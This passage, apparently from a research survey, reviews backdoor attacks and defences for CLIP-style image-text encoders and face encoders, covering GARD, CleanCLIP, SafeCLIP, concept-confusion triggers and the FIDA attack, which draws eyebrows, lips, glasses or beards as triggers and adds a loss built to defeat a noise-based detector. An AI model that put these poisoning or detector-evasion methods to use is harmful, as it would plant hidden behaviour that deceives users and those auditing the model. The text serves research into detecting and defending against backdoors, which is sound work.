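Liu and Zhang argue that poisoned captions can't achieve this kind of control. When they tried Carlini and Terzis's attack, the average similarity between triggered pictures and the target picture rose by at most 0.033. But many attackers don't need triggered pictures to match a specific picture. A caption about a cat carries few details of any particular cat, so a poisoner might fail this test and still get a chatbot to mention a cat.

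### Defences for image-text encoders

SafeCLIP, from *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023), is a defence used while training CLIP. It sorts image-caption pairs into likely safe and risky sets throughout training, and matches images with captions only in the safe set. Most other defences fine-tune a trained model on clean data, with CleanCLIP as the standard baseline. Liang and colleagues warn that such fine-tuning often lowers the attack success rate but can also make the model worse on clean inputs.

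*GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, November 2026) reports the strongest recent results. The team found that searching for harmful changes to an image can expose a backdoor even when the defender doesn't know its trigger or target. For each clean image, they searched for the faint noise that moved its features furthest, then for the small patch that moved them furthest. They then measured how much each change raised the probability of the attacker's target class in two backdoored encoders, one from BadVision and one from BadCLIP, an earlier attack by Liang and colleagues that uses an optimised patch.

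| Backdoor | Rise from faint noise | Rise from a small patch |
|---|---|---|
| BadVision (faint noise over the whole picture) | 30.6 points | 0.03 points |
| BadCLIP (patch) | 0.11 points | 3.4 points |

In each case, the change of the right type raised the target class more than any of the other 999. This was true even for BadVision, which trains the encoder to ignore decoy noise. The search may have succeeded there because it fits the noise to each picture, whereas each of BadVision's decoys is a single pattern that works on every picture.

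GARD makes both kinds of changed picture during fine-tuning and trains the encoder to give them the same features as the clean original. Wang and colleagues tested GARD against six attacks on each of two CLIP encoders. The attacks included BadVision and SIG, a trigger from supervised learning that adds faint regular stripes to the whole picture. The ASR fell below 1% in all twelve cases, while each of the four competing defences failed on at least one attack. GARD used 20,000 clean ImageNet images, compared with 500,000 image-caption pairs for CleanCLIP. The six attacks included BadCLIP but not BadCLIP++, which is designed to survive fine-tuning.

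Some defenses work without changing the encoder's weights. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) presents one for users who have no access to a model's parameters or gradients. The Platonic Defense of Chen, Dong and colleagues also uses only the encoder's outputs. On two attacks against image-text encoders, it reduced the average ASR from 98.8% to zero.

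### Triggers that belong in the picture

A trigger can also go unnoticed because it looks like an ordinary part of the scene. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) describes an extreme case in which the attacker adds nothing to the image. The attacker, who controls training, picks a concept that some images already contain and teaches the model to misclassify those images. No augmentation can remove such a trigger without also destroying content that the encoder needs.

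In *FIDA*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to face encoders. Their program finds the eyes, mouth and jaw in a photograph and draws thicker eyebrows, red lips, glasses or a beard to fit. The attacker fine-tunes a clean encoder with BadEncoder's three losses and a fourth that makes the features of triggered faces change sharply when noise is added. The fourth loss targets defences that detect triggered inputs by their unusual stability. SymND, a noise-based detector, cut the ASR from 99.7% to 1.2% when the attack omitted this loss, but had no effect when the attack included it.

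In the main test, a classifier sorted faces by race and the target was "White". With a SimCLR encoder, the ASR was 99.8% for eyebrows, 98.7% for lips, 96.1% for glasses and 81.9% for beards. The ASR for eyebrows was lower with BYOL (87.7%) and MoCo v2 (80.0%).

The floor in this test is high. When Chen and colleagues removed the loss that ties the trigger to the target, 45.3% of triggered faces still came out as "White", probably because many of the people in the test set are white. The attack itself is real, since the ASR was 99.6% when they counted only faces from other groups. But the floor changes how two of their comparisons look:

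- **GhostEncoder**, with its faint hidden noise, reached 61.8% on the same task, which is only about 16 points above the floor. BadEncoder's visible patch reached 92.6%. Faint noise therefore did poorly on faces too, as the augmentation explanation would suggest.
- **MIMIC**, the distillation defence, left an ASR of 45–46% on race classification. Chen and colleagues call this considerable residual success, but it is about what the classifier would give with no working backdoor. On emotion recognition, MIMIC reduced the ASR to 3–4%. Its real drawback is the loss of 11 to 14 points of clean accuracy.

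Strong blur and JPEG compression at test time also weakened the trigger, and compression left ordinary accuracy fairly usable. Recompressing every photograph takes little compute, so it deserves a proper test as a defence. However, these faces were only 64 pixels wide, and the trigger might survive better in larger pictures.

Chen and colleagues drew all of their triggers digitally, so it is unknown whether real make-up or glasses would activate the backdoor. They also did not measure how often naturally thick eyebrows would activate it.
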